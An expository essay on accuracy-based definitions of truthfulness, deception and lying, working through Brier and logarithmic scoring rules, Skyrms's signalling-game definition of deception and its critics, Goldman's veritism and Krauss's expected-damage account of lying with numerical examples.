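# Defining Truthfulness by Whether It Improves a Listener's Predictions

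## How a statement can be scored by what it does to a listener's forecast

On the accuracy view of truthfulness, a message is truthful to the extent that it brings the listener's expectations closer to the facts, and misleading if it moves them further away. Philosophers, economists and writers on rationality have developed several versions of this view, some for human conversation and some for animal signals. The older and still more common approach starts from the speaker. According to Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, nearly every philosopher who has defined lying requires the liar to believe that what she says is false.

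Judging a statement by its effect on a listener requires a way to measure how close the listener's expectations are to the facts. Meteorologists and statisticians developed one to grade forecasters who give a probability of rain rather than a yes or no. A listener also has a forecast, even if he never states it, and the same arithmetic can score it before and after he hears the statement.

### Credences, and how a message moves them

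A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). People report credences when they say they are 70% sure they switched off the gas, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). Describing listeners only as believing or disbelieving a claim misses much of what messages do. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a weather report may raise people's credence in rain without making anyone believe that it will rain, and a big bet at the poker table may create just enough doubt for an opponent to fold.

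Before hearing a message, a listener has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain this afternoon. This is his prior. A speaker then tells him "it will rain", and his credence rises to 0.8.

The standard rule for updating credences is conditionalization. When a person learns something for certain, his new credence in a claim is his old credence that both were true, divided by his old credence in what he learned. Here the listener learns for certain only that the speaker said the words. Suppose his credence in rain starts at 0.5, and he thinks she says the words on 80% of afternoons when rain is on the way and 20% of afternoons that stay dry. Before she speaks, his credence is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 that he will hear the words and it will rain, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 that he will hear them and it will stay dry. His total credence that he will hear the words is therefore 0.50, so once he hears them, his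 credence in rain rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

How far his forecast moves therefore depends on what he believes about her habits. A listener who thought she would say the same thing whatever the weather would stay at 0.5, and one who thought she never said it before a dry afternoon would move to 1. Some theorists define a signal's meaning as the way it makes a receiver update, as in the formal sender-receiver models discussed in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay from the rationality forum LessWrong.

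### Two scores for a credence

Unlike a belief, which is either true or false, a credence can be more or less accurate. A scoring rule uses the facts to assign a number to a credence's accuracy. Philosophers dispute which rule is right, but Krauss notes that they widely agree the score should improve as the credence approaches 1 for a true claim or 0 for a false one.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the rule that now carries his name. Write p for the credence in an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The one-event version, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it, is

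Brier score = (p − y)²

This score is a penalty from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Brier's own formula adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, which makes his figures twice as large.

The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 1952 paper by Good, depends only on the probability a person gave to what turned out true:

Logarithmic score = log₂(p) if the event happens, log₂(1 − p) if it does not

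A higher logarithmic score is better, and 0 is perfect. Many statisticians reverse its sign and treat it as a penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability given to the truth lowers the score by one bit. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. Someone certain of a falsehood gets a Brier penalty of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

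For the listener and his rain the figures come out as follows.

| | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Logarithmic, rain | Logarithmic, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| After the message (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| Change in accuracy | better by 0.21 | worse by 0.39 | better by 0.68 bits | worse by 1.32 bits |

He could lose more than he could gain under both scores. The move still looks worthwhile to him, because at a credence of 0.8 he expects an average improvement of 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09 on the Brier score. Whether he is right to expect this depends on whether he has read the speaker correctly.

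Both rules are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a person, judging by her own credence, can never expect a better score from reporting some other number. It is strictly proper if she expects a worse score from every other number. Brier was looking for this property in 1950, before it had a name. He had seen grading systems that tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant announcing something other than what they thought would happen to get a better score.

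Suppose a forecaster's real credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, she gets a perfect score seven times in ten and the full penalty of 1 the other three, which averages 0.30. Retreating to a cautious 0.5 gives her 0.25. In general, a forecaster with real credence q who reports r expects a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

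The term q(1 − q) is the penalty due to her own uncertainty, and her report doesn't affect it. The term (r − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals q. The logarithmic score gives the same result, since q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r) is also highest when r equals q.

Plausible-looking rules can lack this property. One such rule gives the forecaster points equal to the probability she gave to what happened. If her real credence is 0.7, she expects 0.58 points for saying 0.7 and 0.70 points for claiming certainty, so she does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this linear score despite what they call its intuitive appeal.

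Propriety has a second consequence, which matters more for the accuracy view. The formula above also holds when r is someone else's credence. A speaker with credence q expects a listener with credence r to score worse than she does by (r − q)², so she expects him to score best if he shares her credence.

### Four questions about one remark

Someone who asks whether the speaker was honest about the rain may be asking whether her words were true, whether she believed them, whether the listener's forecast became more accurate, or whether he then acted better. These questions often have the same answer, which is presumably why people use one word for all of them in everyday talk, but each answer depends on something different.

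Whether the statement "it will rain" is true depends only on the weather, while its sincerity depends on whether the speaker believes it. If a speaker thinks rain is unlikely but says "it will rain" to keep the park to herself, and it then pours, her statement is true but insincere, and the listener's Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If a speaker who is 90% sure of rain says the same thing and the afternoon stays dry, the statement is false but sincere, and the listener's penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.64. A true statement also doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast, because a listener who ignores it and stays at 0.5 gets the same score as before, whether or not it rains.

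Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways weather forecasts can be good: consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement; quality, the match between forecasts and what happened; and value, the benefit people get from using the forecasts. These correspond to sincerity, accuracy and better action. Murphy did not list the truth of the words separately, and doing so would be hard for probability forecasts, since a dry day does not make "70% chance of rain" false. Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied the scheme to records of forecasts and observations, but had to leave out consistency because such records do not show the forecasters' private judgements.

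In economics, *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage by what an observer would need to know to identify each. Identifying a lie requires knowing the accepted meanings of messages, while identifying deception requires a model of how the audience interprets them. Identifying damage requires looking at the consequences. Sobel finds that lying and deception can each occur without the other.

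Accurate credences generally help people get what they want, and Krauss bases the blame for lying on that connection, but it can fail in a single case. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 for the listener and carrying an umbrella is a smaller loss, t. He then does best to carry one whenever his credence in rain is above t. Suppose also that a message raises that credence from 0.5 to 0.8. If the umbrella is light, with t = 0.3, he takes it either way, and the message changes only his score. If it is heavy, with t = 0.6, he takes it only because of the message, which leaves him 0.4 better off if it rains and 0.6 worse off if it does not.

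Payoff matches accuracy again when it is averaged over many possible decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who built on work by the statistician Mark Schervish. Grading a credence by the average payoff of the choices it leads to, over some smooth spread of possible decisions, gives a strictly proper score, and every continuous strictly proper score comes from some such spread. In the umbrella example, if all values of t between 0 and 1 count equally, the listener's average loss, compared with knowing the weather in advance, is exactly half his Brier score. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the logarithmic score comes from a spread that gives much more weight to values of t near 0 and 1, where a person acts on a slim chance or waits for near certainty.

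### The general form, and what it leaves open

The accuracy view takes the question about the listener's accuracy and makes it the test of truthfulness. In its general form:

truthfulness of a message = listener's accuracy after the message − accuracy at a baseline

Accuracy here is any score on which higher is better, such as the logarithmic score or the Brier score with its sign reversed. A message is truthful to the degree that it raises the listener's score above that of their prior, and misleading if it lowers it. If it rains, "it will rain" raises the sign-reversed Brier score by 0.21, or the logarithmic score by 0.68 bits.

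This definition is incomplete until four things are specified, one of which is the baseline. The baseline could be the accuracy of the listener's prior or the accuracy that another available message would have produced. If the speaker had shown the listener a radar image that moved his forecast to 0.95, his penalty when it rained would have been 0.0025, and by that standard her statement left him worse off by nearly 0.04. Meteorologists face the same choice when they grade a forecaster against a reference forecast. Brier tabulated ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions, and the forecaster's penalty was 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have given a penalty of 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have given 0.44, so the forecaster's margin depends on which constant forecast is the reference.

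A definition must also settle whether to judge a statement by its actual effect on the listener's accuracy or by the effect the speaker expects. Fallis and Lewis use the actual effect, so a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Krauss uses the loss of accuracy that the speaker expects a trusting listener to suffer. *A Criteron for Deception*, another LessWrong essay, similarly tests whether the speaker, by her own model of the listener, moves his picture of things away from hers. The two approaches can give different verdicts. Suppose the speaker's credence in rain is 0.6 and her words move the listener's from 0.5 to 0.8. She expects him to do worse than she does by 0.01 at 0.5 and by 0.04 at 0.8, so she expects her words to harm him. If it then rains, they have helped him by 0.21.

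The score also depends on which question the listener is scored on. Suppose he has a football match at three o'clock and thinks that, if it rains at all this afternoon, there is a 90% chance that it will rain on the match. When his credence in rain this afternoon rises from 0.5 to 0.8, his credence in a wet match rises from 0.45 to 0.72. The match stays dry and the rain arrives at five. His score improves by 0.21 on rain this afternoon and worsens by 0.32 on rain during the match. If the two changes are added, the same true sentence counts as misleading by 0.11, but a different weighting of the questions could reverse the result.

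The last thing to specify is which score to use. For a yes-or-no claim, all the usual scores agree that a listener's forecast improves when his credence in the truth rises. But they can disagree about whether a speaker should expect her statement to improve it. If her statement would move his credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.8, she expects it to help him under the Brier score when her own credence is above 0.65, and under the logarithmic score when it is above 0.661. A speaker who is 65.5% sure of rain would therefore expect to improve his forecast slightly under the Brier score and worsen it slightly under the logarithmic score.

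## Deception as a signal that lowers the receiver's accuracy

The definition so far assumes a listener with credences, but many of the animals that mislead one another probably have none. Fork-tailed drongos, for example, scare meerkats off their prey with false alarm calls and then steal the food. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that the bird need not intend to give the meerkat a false belief, because natural selection can preserve the call simply because it gets the bird food. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, say that subordinate capuchin monkeys use false alarms in a similar way against dominant ones.

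Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing that person to have a false belief. Under this definition, a creature too simple to have intentions about another's beliefs cannot deceive. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that refers to neither beliefs nor intentions. He wanted a theory of signalling that would cover insects and bacteria as well as people, so his definition had to apply to receivers that may have no mental life.

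### Sender-receiver games

Skyrms worked with a kind of game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes a sender who sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver who can act but sees only the signs. The receiver's act affects both players in ways that depend on the state. Lewis's players agree about which act is best in each state, so both gain if they settle on a code, and the signs don't need to mean anything beforehand.

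Those players were rational agents who already had thoughts about the world, which limited what the model could explain. Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same codes without anyone understanding the process. Fallis and Peter Lewis describe this process with urns. Each state has its own urn of coloured balls, with a colour for each available signal. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball at random from that state's urn and uses the matching signal. The payoff then determines how many balls of that colour are added or removed. Skyrms usually assumes the replicator dynamics, under which a signal becomes more common in a state exactly when it earns the sender more than the average for that state.

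If the players rank the receiver's acts in opposite orders in every state, the receiver would use anything it learned from the signals against the sender. The signals therefore carry no information in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Deception requires a mixture of shared and opposed interests, so that the receiver has a reason to listen and the sender has a reason to mislead.

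Birch explains that the receiver's probabilities in these games are the objective probabilities of the states given the signal, rather than credences. They depend on how often senders actually use the signal in each state. The calculation is the same one that raised the listener's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, except that it uses the speaker's actual habits instead of the listener's opinion of them.

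### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms measures what a signal does to a state by comparing the state's probability with and without the signal:

information about a state = log₂(probability given the signal / probability without it)

The figure is positive for states that the signal makes more probable and negative for states that it makes less probable. A signal is misleading if it makes the true state less probable or any false state more probable. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures benefit and harm against what each player would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

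One of his own games shows how this works. Fallis and Lewis turn it into a story about an imaginary species with three equally common types of female. When a male meets a female, he hears her call and then chooses where to mate. Each cell of the table lists her payoff first and his second.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
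| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one call and aquatic females have another. After hearing the shared call, the male assigns probability 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic, and his best choice is the beach, which guarantees him a payoff of 8. If the caller is amphibious, her call misleads by Skyrms's test because it has raised the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. It also counts as deceptive, because she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Skyrms used games of this kind to argue, against Kant, that universal deception could persist at an equilibrium.

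### The empty cup

Fallis and Lewis reply that the amphibious female has not misled anyone. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds it empty. His probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), exactly as the male's did. If the ball is under the second cup, he now gives a higher probability to the false possibility that it is under the first. Yet whichever of the other two cups hides the ball, he has made progress, because he now knows one place where it is not. Skyrms's test would classify as misleading every discovery that rules out one false possibility but leaves another open.

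Godfrey-Smith makes the same complaint about the shared call. He argues that the call means the caller is terrestrial or amphibious, which is true. This is less specific than what she knows, but it isn't deceptive.

The test also gives strange results when one piece of evidence follows another. The first state in the next table is the true one. The Brier penalty is the sum of the squared errors for all three states, as in Brier's original formula.

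| | State 1 (true) | State 2 | State 3 | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | −1.58 |
| After one piece of evidence | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.56 | −1.32 |
| After another | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

The first step raises the probability of state 2 and the second raises that of state 3, so by Skyrms's test both are misleading. Together, though, they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones, which is an improvement by the same test. Evidence that reversed the first step would also be misleading, because it would raise the probability of state 3 from 1/5 back to 1/3. A receiver could then be misled twice and end up with his original probabilities.

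To repair the definition, Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Both steps in the table then count as improvements, and so does turning over the empty cup, which cuts the Brier penalty from 0.67 to 0.50 and adds 0.58 bits to the logarithmic score. They don't choose between the scores, since every measure of inaccuracy that formal epistemologists have proposed agrees about these cases. Skyrms already used a suitable measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, to express how far a signal moves the probabilities. Godfrey-Smith shows that this divergence, when used to measure the distance from the truth, reduces to the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

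Under the repaired test, some signals that nobody would call deceptive no longer count as misleading. In Birch's example, a sender has fewer signals than there are states, so an ambiguous signal may be the most helpful one available. Skyrms's test counts such signals as misleading and relies on the payoff conditions to keep them from counting as deceptive. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that these conditions are not enough, because some perfectly cooperative signalling still counts as deceptive on Skyrms's account. An awkward consequence of the repair is that a predatory firefly's imitation of another species' mating flash stops being misleading once the prey have adapted to it. Fallis and Lewis accepted this at first but rejected it in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021).

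### What the sender's benefit is for

A signal can lower the receiver's accuracy by accident, as when a lookout mistakes a branch for a snake. The traditional definition of deception excludes such accidents by requiring an intention to mislead. Skyrms instead requires that the sender benefit, reasoning that this benefit will keep the misleading signal in use. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* adds that the reward can be purely mechanical, since behaviour that is rewarded more can become more frequent even if no one enjoys the reward.

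Fallis and Lewis accept the reasoning but think Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with the wrong thing. Their Game 2 has only terrestrial and amphibious females, again equally common, and different payoffs.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females have three calls. The names in the next table are only labels, since a call gets its meaning from how the females use it.

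| | "Terrestrial" call | "Amphibious" call | Neutral call |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often terrestrial females use it | 3/4 | never | 1/4 |
| How often amphibious females use it | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Male's probabilities (terrestrial, amphibious) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Where he does best to go | dry land | water | beach |
| What an amphibious female gets | 4 | 0 | 12 |

When an amphibious female gives the terrestrial call, she lowers the male's probability for her true type from 1/2 to 1/3, which is misleading by any standard. She gets 4 and he gets 0, whereas if he had known her type, she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. This meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception. But the neutral call would have earned her 12 without misleading anyone. The terrestrial call earns less than her average of 4.5 over the three calls, so it becomes rarer under the replicator dynamics.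 Since nothing sustains it, it may just be a mistake.

Judging whole strategies instead of single calls doesn't fix the definition. This mixture of calls earns the females 8.3 on average. That is an improvement if they previously revealed their type every time, which earns 6, and the misleading call might then exist because it benefits them. But if they previously all gave the same call, which earns 12, the mixture makes them worse off. Skyrms's comparison with a fully informed male gives the same result in both cases.

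Skyrms's definition can also miss deception. In another of their games, all three types of female would do best if males knew their type, but they have only two calls. Terrestrial females use one, and amphibious and aquatic females share the other. A male who hears the shared call acts as if the female is aquatic, so an amphibious female gets only 2. If she uses the terrestrial call instead, she gets 5 and the male gets nothing, so this behavior spreads. Once amphibious females use the terrestrial call two times in seven, a male who hears it faces a 7/9 probability that the caller is terrestrial, 2/9 that she is amphibious and 0 that she is aquatic. If she is amphibious, the call has lowered the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 2/9. The call misleads the male, and it persists because amphibious females benefit from it. Yet Skyrms's definition does not count it as deceptive, because an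 amphibious female would have got 10 if the male had known her type.

Fallis and Lewis have no general formula to replace Skyrms's. They accept different kinds of evidence that a misleading signal is not an accident, such as that it is part of an equilibrium or that it becomes more common under the replicator dynamics. They concede that nobody has yet stated necessary and sufficient conditions.

Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the receiver must lose, because it would rule out white lies and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender keeps misleading him. Skyrms himself did not think the requirement mattered much. Birch offers a possible example from nature of deception that helps the receiver. Young pied babblers associate a purring call with food, and after an alarm the adults purr when they have no food in order to lead the young away from a predator. The call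 indicates a higher probability of food when there is none, but the fledglings are better off for following it. Whether the adults also benefit depends on how benefit is defined, since an act that is bad for an animal can still help its genes by saving relatives. Fallis and Lewis count that as a benefit to the sender.

### Uses that would undermine the signal, and uses that depart from the norm

Other critics of Skyrms have tried to define deception without reference to whether the receiver's probabilities become less accurate. Godfrey-Smith starts with the example of a male vervet monkey that gives fake alarm calls to keep a rival from joining the group. The alarm call exists for a definite reason, but senders have some leeway to exploit it. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help maintain the sender-receiver system from uses that would undermine it if they became more common,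 and he calls the second kind deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test. They ask whether the receiver would eventually do better to respond differently if senders used a signal more and more often in a given state. If so, that use of the signal is non-maintaining. They then apply the test to the game with three types of female, this time with three calls. Terrestrial females give the "terrestrial" call seven times in nine and the "amphibious" call otherwise. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have a call of their own. The male goes to the beach on hearing either of the first two calls.

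An amphibious female who gives the terrestrial call misleads the male, since his probabilities become (7/9, 2/9, 0). But even if every amphibious female gave that call every time, the beach would still be his best choice. Fallis and Lewis conclude that a use can be deceptive without being non-maintaining. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because they call the signal deceptive on the grounds that it misleads and belongs to an equilibrium that gives the females the maximum payoff, but an amphibious female gets 10 from either call. Her payoff therefore doesn't explain why she would choose the misleading one. Fallis and Lewis make a similar complaint about Skyrms.

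Their argument in the other direction is stronger. When an amphibious female gives the amphibious call, the male's probabilities become (2/9, 7/9, 0), so the true state becomes more probable and both false ones less probable. But if she gave that call more than eight times in nine, he would become confident enough of her type to take her to the water, where she gets only 2. Her use of the call is therefore non-maintaining even though it informs him. A definition that counts it as deceptive fails to distinguish misleading a receiver from giving him information that would undermine the arrangement if given more often.

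McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, looks at the population of senders instead. If receivers know how senders in general use a signal but not how a particular sender uses it, that sender can exploit the general use, like someone who says "I love you" without meaning it in a community where most people mean it. In Fallis and Lewis's statement of the definition, a sender misuses a signal if the true state is more probable given that this sender sent it than given that an average sender did, and some false state is less probable. A receiver who relies on the average therefore gives the true state too low a probability and a false state too high a one. McWhirter counts misuse as deception only if it also meets Skyrms's conditions about benefit and harm. In his dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, he applied the definition to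 begging by chicks and bluffing by mantis shrimps, and agreed with Skyrms that universal deception at equilibrium is possible.

McWhirter's definition compares the receiver's beliefs after a signal with what he could have believed had he known how that individual sender uses it, while Fallis and Lewis's compares them with his beliefs before the signal. Fallis and Lewis object that McWhirter defines misuse as a departure from average use, so if every sender misleads in the same way, nobody misuses the signal. They also describe a rogue who misuses a signal while informing the receiver. When the signal comes from an average sender, the receiver's probabilities for three states move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The rogue sends it only in the first two states, so receivers who knew it came from him would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If he sends it in the first state to a receiver who doesn't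 know this, the receiver's probability for the true state rises from 1/3 to 2/5, which is an improvement by Fallis and Lewis's standard but falls short of the 1/2 that McWhirter's uses as the baseline. Birch raises a similar problem, that a sender may depart from the norm because it has found a way to convey more information.

### Goldman's test for whole practices

The same measure can apply to a community's communication habits as well as to single signals. In *Social Epistemology*, an article drawn largely from his book *Knowledge in a Social World*, Goldman (1999) calls a social practice intellectually good if it increases people's possession of truth on average, an approach he calls "veritistic". A practice can be as small as asking a friend or as large as a free market in ideas. *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) extends the inquiry to editors, publishers, referees, communication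 technologies and legal arrangements.

In *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, Olsson (2011) explains that the veritistic value of a person's state of belief on a question that interests her is her credence in the true answer. If Mary's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 and it rains, the value is 0.8. A practice gets credit for raising this value and loses credit for lowering it. In Goldman's example, four people have credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true claim before the practice is applied, and 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 afterward. Their average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice gets credit, even though it made one person less accurate by lowering their credence from 0.90 to 0.60. The practice's final score is an average over many such applications, with different groups and starting credences.

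Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that updating by conditionalization on evidence, including testimony, raises a hearer's expected credence in the truth under certain conditions. The hearer must start with a credence other than 0 or 1 and correctly judge how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, and those two likelihoods must differ. Suppose the listener from the rain example is right about the speaker's habits. If rain is on the way, he has an 80% chance of hearing the words and moving to 0.8, and a 20% chance of not hearing them and moving to 0.2. On average he ends at 0.68, up from 0.5, and his credence in a dry afternoon rises by the same amount when the afternoon will be dry. If he had her habits backwards, the average would fall to 0.32. The result therefore depends on how well the hearer understands the speaker as well as on what she says, and Goldman admits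 that getting the likelihoods right is hard.

His measure has a weakness that his examples don't show. Credence in the true answer is the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery reject, so a speaker who thinks rain is only likely would expect to help the listener most, by this measure, by making him certain of it. The measure works well enough for grading a practice once the answers are known, but it would be a poor instruction for a speaker who doesn't know them.

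Assessors often don't know the answers either. Olsson replies that this matters less than it seems, because many practices are equally reliable whichever answer is true. Someone can judge whether to ask a meteorologist without knowing tomorrow's weather. When a practice's reliability depends on which answer is true, as with many medical tests, he weights the practice's value under each answer by that answer's probability. Many comparisons are still hard to settle by reflection. For example, Olsson finds it difficult to tell whether lying damages a community's beliefs more than bullshitting, which means talking without regard for the truth, and he proposes using computer simulation to find out.

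### Doing without intention

A definition of deception that doesn't refer to intentions can be applied to a monkey without knowing what the monkey was thinking. It can be hard to tell whether a primate deceives intentionally, which Artiga and Paternotte consider a reason to want a common account of human and animal deception. An observer who knows the states, the signals, their frequencies and the payoffs can calculate whether a signal misleads and whether it is likely to last.

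In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) later argued that such definitions leave out something essential, because deception involves making a receiver misrepresent the world, and the players in these games need not represent it at all. On their account, a deceptive trait partly copies some model and has the function of causing the same representation as the model would, but with false content. This covers a stick insect, which resembles a twig but in their view sends no signal. However, the account needs a theory of what simple creatures represent, a disputed matter that Skyrms was trying to avoid.

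They also cite the double bluff, in which a speaker who knows the listener distrusts her truthfully tells him that a road is dangerous so that he will think it safe. This is a good objection to any definition that requires a false signal. It doesn't apply to the repaired accuracy test, which counts the warning as misleading because it lowers the probability the listener assigns to the road being dangerous.

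Human deceivers are a harder case because some deceive with nothing to gain. Fallis and Lewis concede that a framework built on costs and benefits may not capture them. They answer that people usually mislead others because they benefit from it. This is probably true, but it makes the benefit something that usually accompanies human deception rather than part of what it is.

Some people also mislead others without meaning to and benefit from it. Suppose a man sincerely believes in a useless tonic and sells it door to door. His pitch makes customers more confident that the tonic works, and he keeps using the pitch because it sells the tonic. Skyrms's definition and the repaired version both count the pitch as deceptive, and on Goldman's measure it does as much harm as the same words from a swindler.

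## Lying as expected damage to the listener's accuracy

The sincere tonic seller and the swindler leave their customers equally misinformed, but only the swindler expects to. Krauss's account of lying reflects this difference, so a seller who expects his pitch to bring his customers closer to the truth is not lying to them.

### Why liars are to blame

Krauss starts with why liars are blameworthy, when they are. Inaccurate credences tend to keep people from getting what they want, so a liar who expects to make a trusting listener less accurate exposes him to a risk. Krauss distinguishes epistemic damage, the accuracy the listener actually loses, from expected epistemic damage, the loss the liar expects. He ties blame to the expected damage, so a liar can be blameworthy even if she is mistaken and her statement turns out to be true.

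The calculation uses the speaker's own credence, q, because she ought to adopt any other credence that she thought would score better. Krauss does not commit himself to a particular score. By the earlier formula for the Brier score, a statement that moves the listener's credence from r₀ to r₁ has

expected epistemic damage = (r₁ − q)² − (r₀ − q)²

Suppose "it will rain" moves the listener's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.8. He hears the same words however confident the speaker is, so the size of this move does not depend on her credence in rain, q. The damage she expects does depend on q, and equals 0.39 − 0.6q. This is 0.39 if she is certain it will stay dry, 0.33 if she gives rain a 10% chance, and 0.15 if she gives it 40%. Krauss holds that, other things being equal, she is more to blame the more damage she expects. In his dissertation, *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology* (2019), he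 adds that a lie about heart medication is worse than a lie about the weather even if it does less epistemic damage.

The usual definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false, which looks arbitrary on this account. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain may not be confident enough to count as believing it will rain. If she says it won't, she expects a trusting listener to end up worse off, just as a liar does, but the usual definition does not count her statement as a lie. Krauss compares this to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. Such a rule might be practical, for example if police had to investigate every theft, but it would not reflect a deep difference between taking $100 and taking $40. He concludes that either the belief requirement is wrong or lying is not a very interesting concept, and he prefers to give up the belief requirement.

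He does not infer that some lies are more fully lies than others. Stealing $100 is worse than stealing $1, but it is no more a theft. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, disagrees and defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the speaker's credence in it. "I think" weakens an assertion and "I swear" strengthens it. Jung's measure requires no information about the listener.

### The worse-off requirement

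Krauss proposes replacing the belief requirement with the worse-off requirement. When a speaker says that p, she is lying about p only if, by her own estimate, the expected epistemic damage to her audience with respect to p is greater than 0, supposing that the audience trusts her about p at all.

The damage must be to the listener's accuracy about p itself. A speaker can do similar harm by using a true statement to suggest something false, and Krauss can blame her on similar grounds but does not call that a lie. The requirement does cover what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a knowledge-lie, which is meant to stop someone from knowing the truth without convincing him of the opposite. The listener usually still becomes more confident in the falsehood.

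Krauss's requirement supposes that the audience trusts the speaker, because otherwise bald-faced lies could not count as lies. The speaker does not expect anyone to believe them, so she expects no damage from them. Philosophers disagree about whether they are lies, and Krauss wants his requirement to suit both sides. Those who think lying requires an intention to deceive can add that the speaker must expect the audience to trust her. Jung objects that Krauss's account excludes bald-faced lies because they leave nobody worse off, but this overlooks the supposition of trust. The objection holds only for an audience so certain of the truth that even trusting the speaker would not change its beliefs.

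In the dissertation, Krauss lists what the speaker's estimate depends on: her own credence, her scoring rule, and her guesses about the listener's starting credence and how far he trusts her. She can often base these guesses on general knowledge, as when a doctor knows how patients usually respond to doctors. Since listeners differ, the same sentence can be a lie to one person but not to another. Suppose a speaker who is 60% sure of rain says "it will rain" to two people. One raises his credence from 0.5 to 0.8, which she expects to make him less accurate by 0.03. The other raises his from 0.2 to 0.5, which she expects to make him more accurate by 0.15. Krauss accepts this consequence and compares it to overturning a raft that carries one person who can swim and one who can't.

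### The speaker who is 51% sure

Krauss was not the first to propose replacing the belief requirement. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, defends a rival condition, that a liar must be more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. Krauss's example against it is a speaker whose credence in a claim is 0.51 and who knows that her listener's is 0.5. If the claim is that it will rain, she says "it will rain", and he moves to 0.8 because he takes her to be far more confident than she is. By her lights his expected Brier penalty rises by

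(0.8 − 0.51)² − (0.5 − 0.51)² = 0.0841 − 0.0001 = 0.084

If her credence were 0.49 instead of 0.51, the expected damage would be 0.096, which is hardly different, but Marsili's condition would then allow her statement to be a lie. Marsili replies that people have no clear intuition about whether the 51% speaker is lying.

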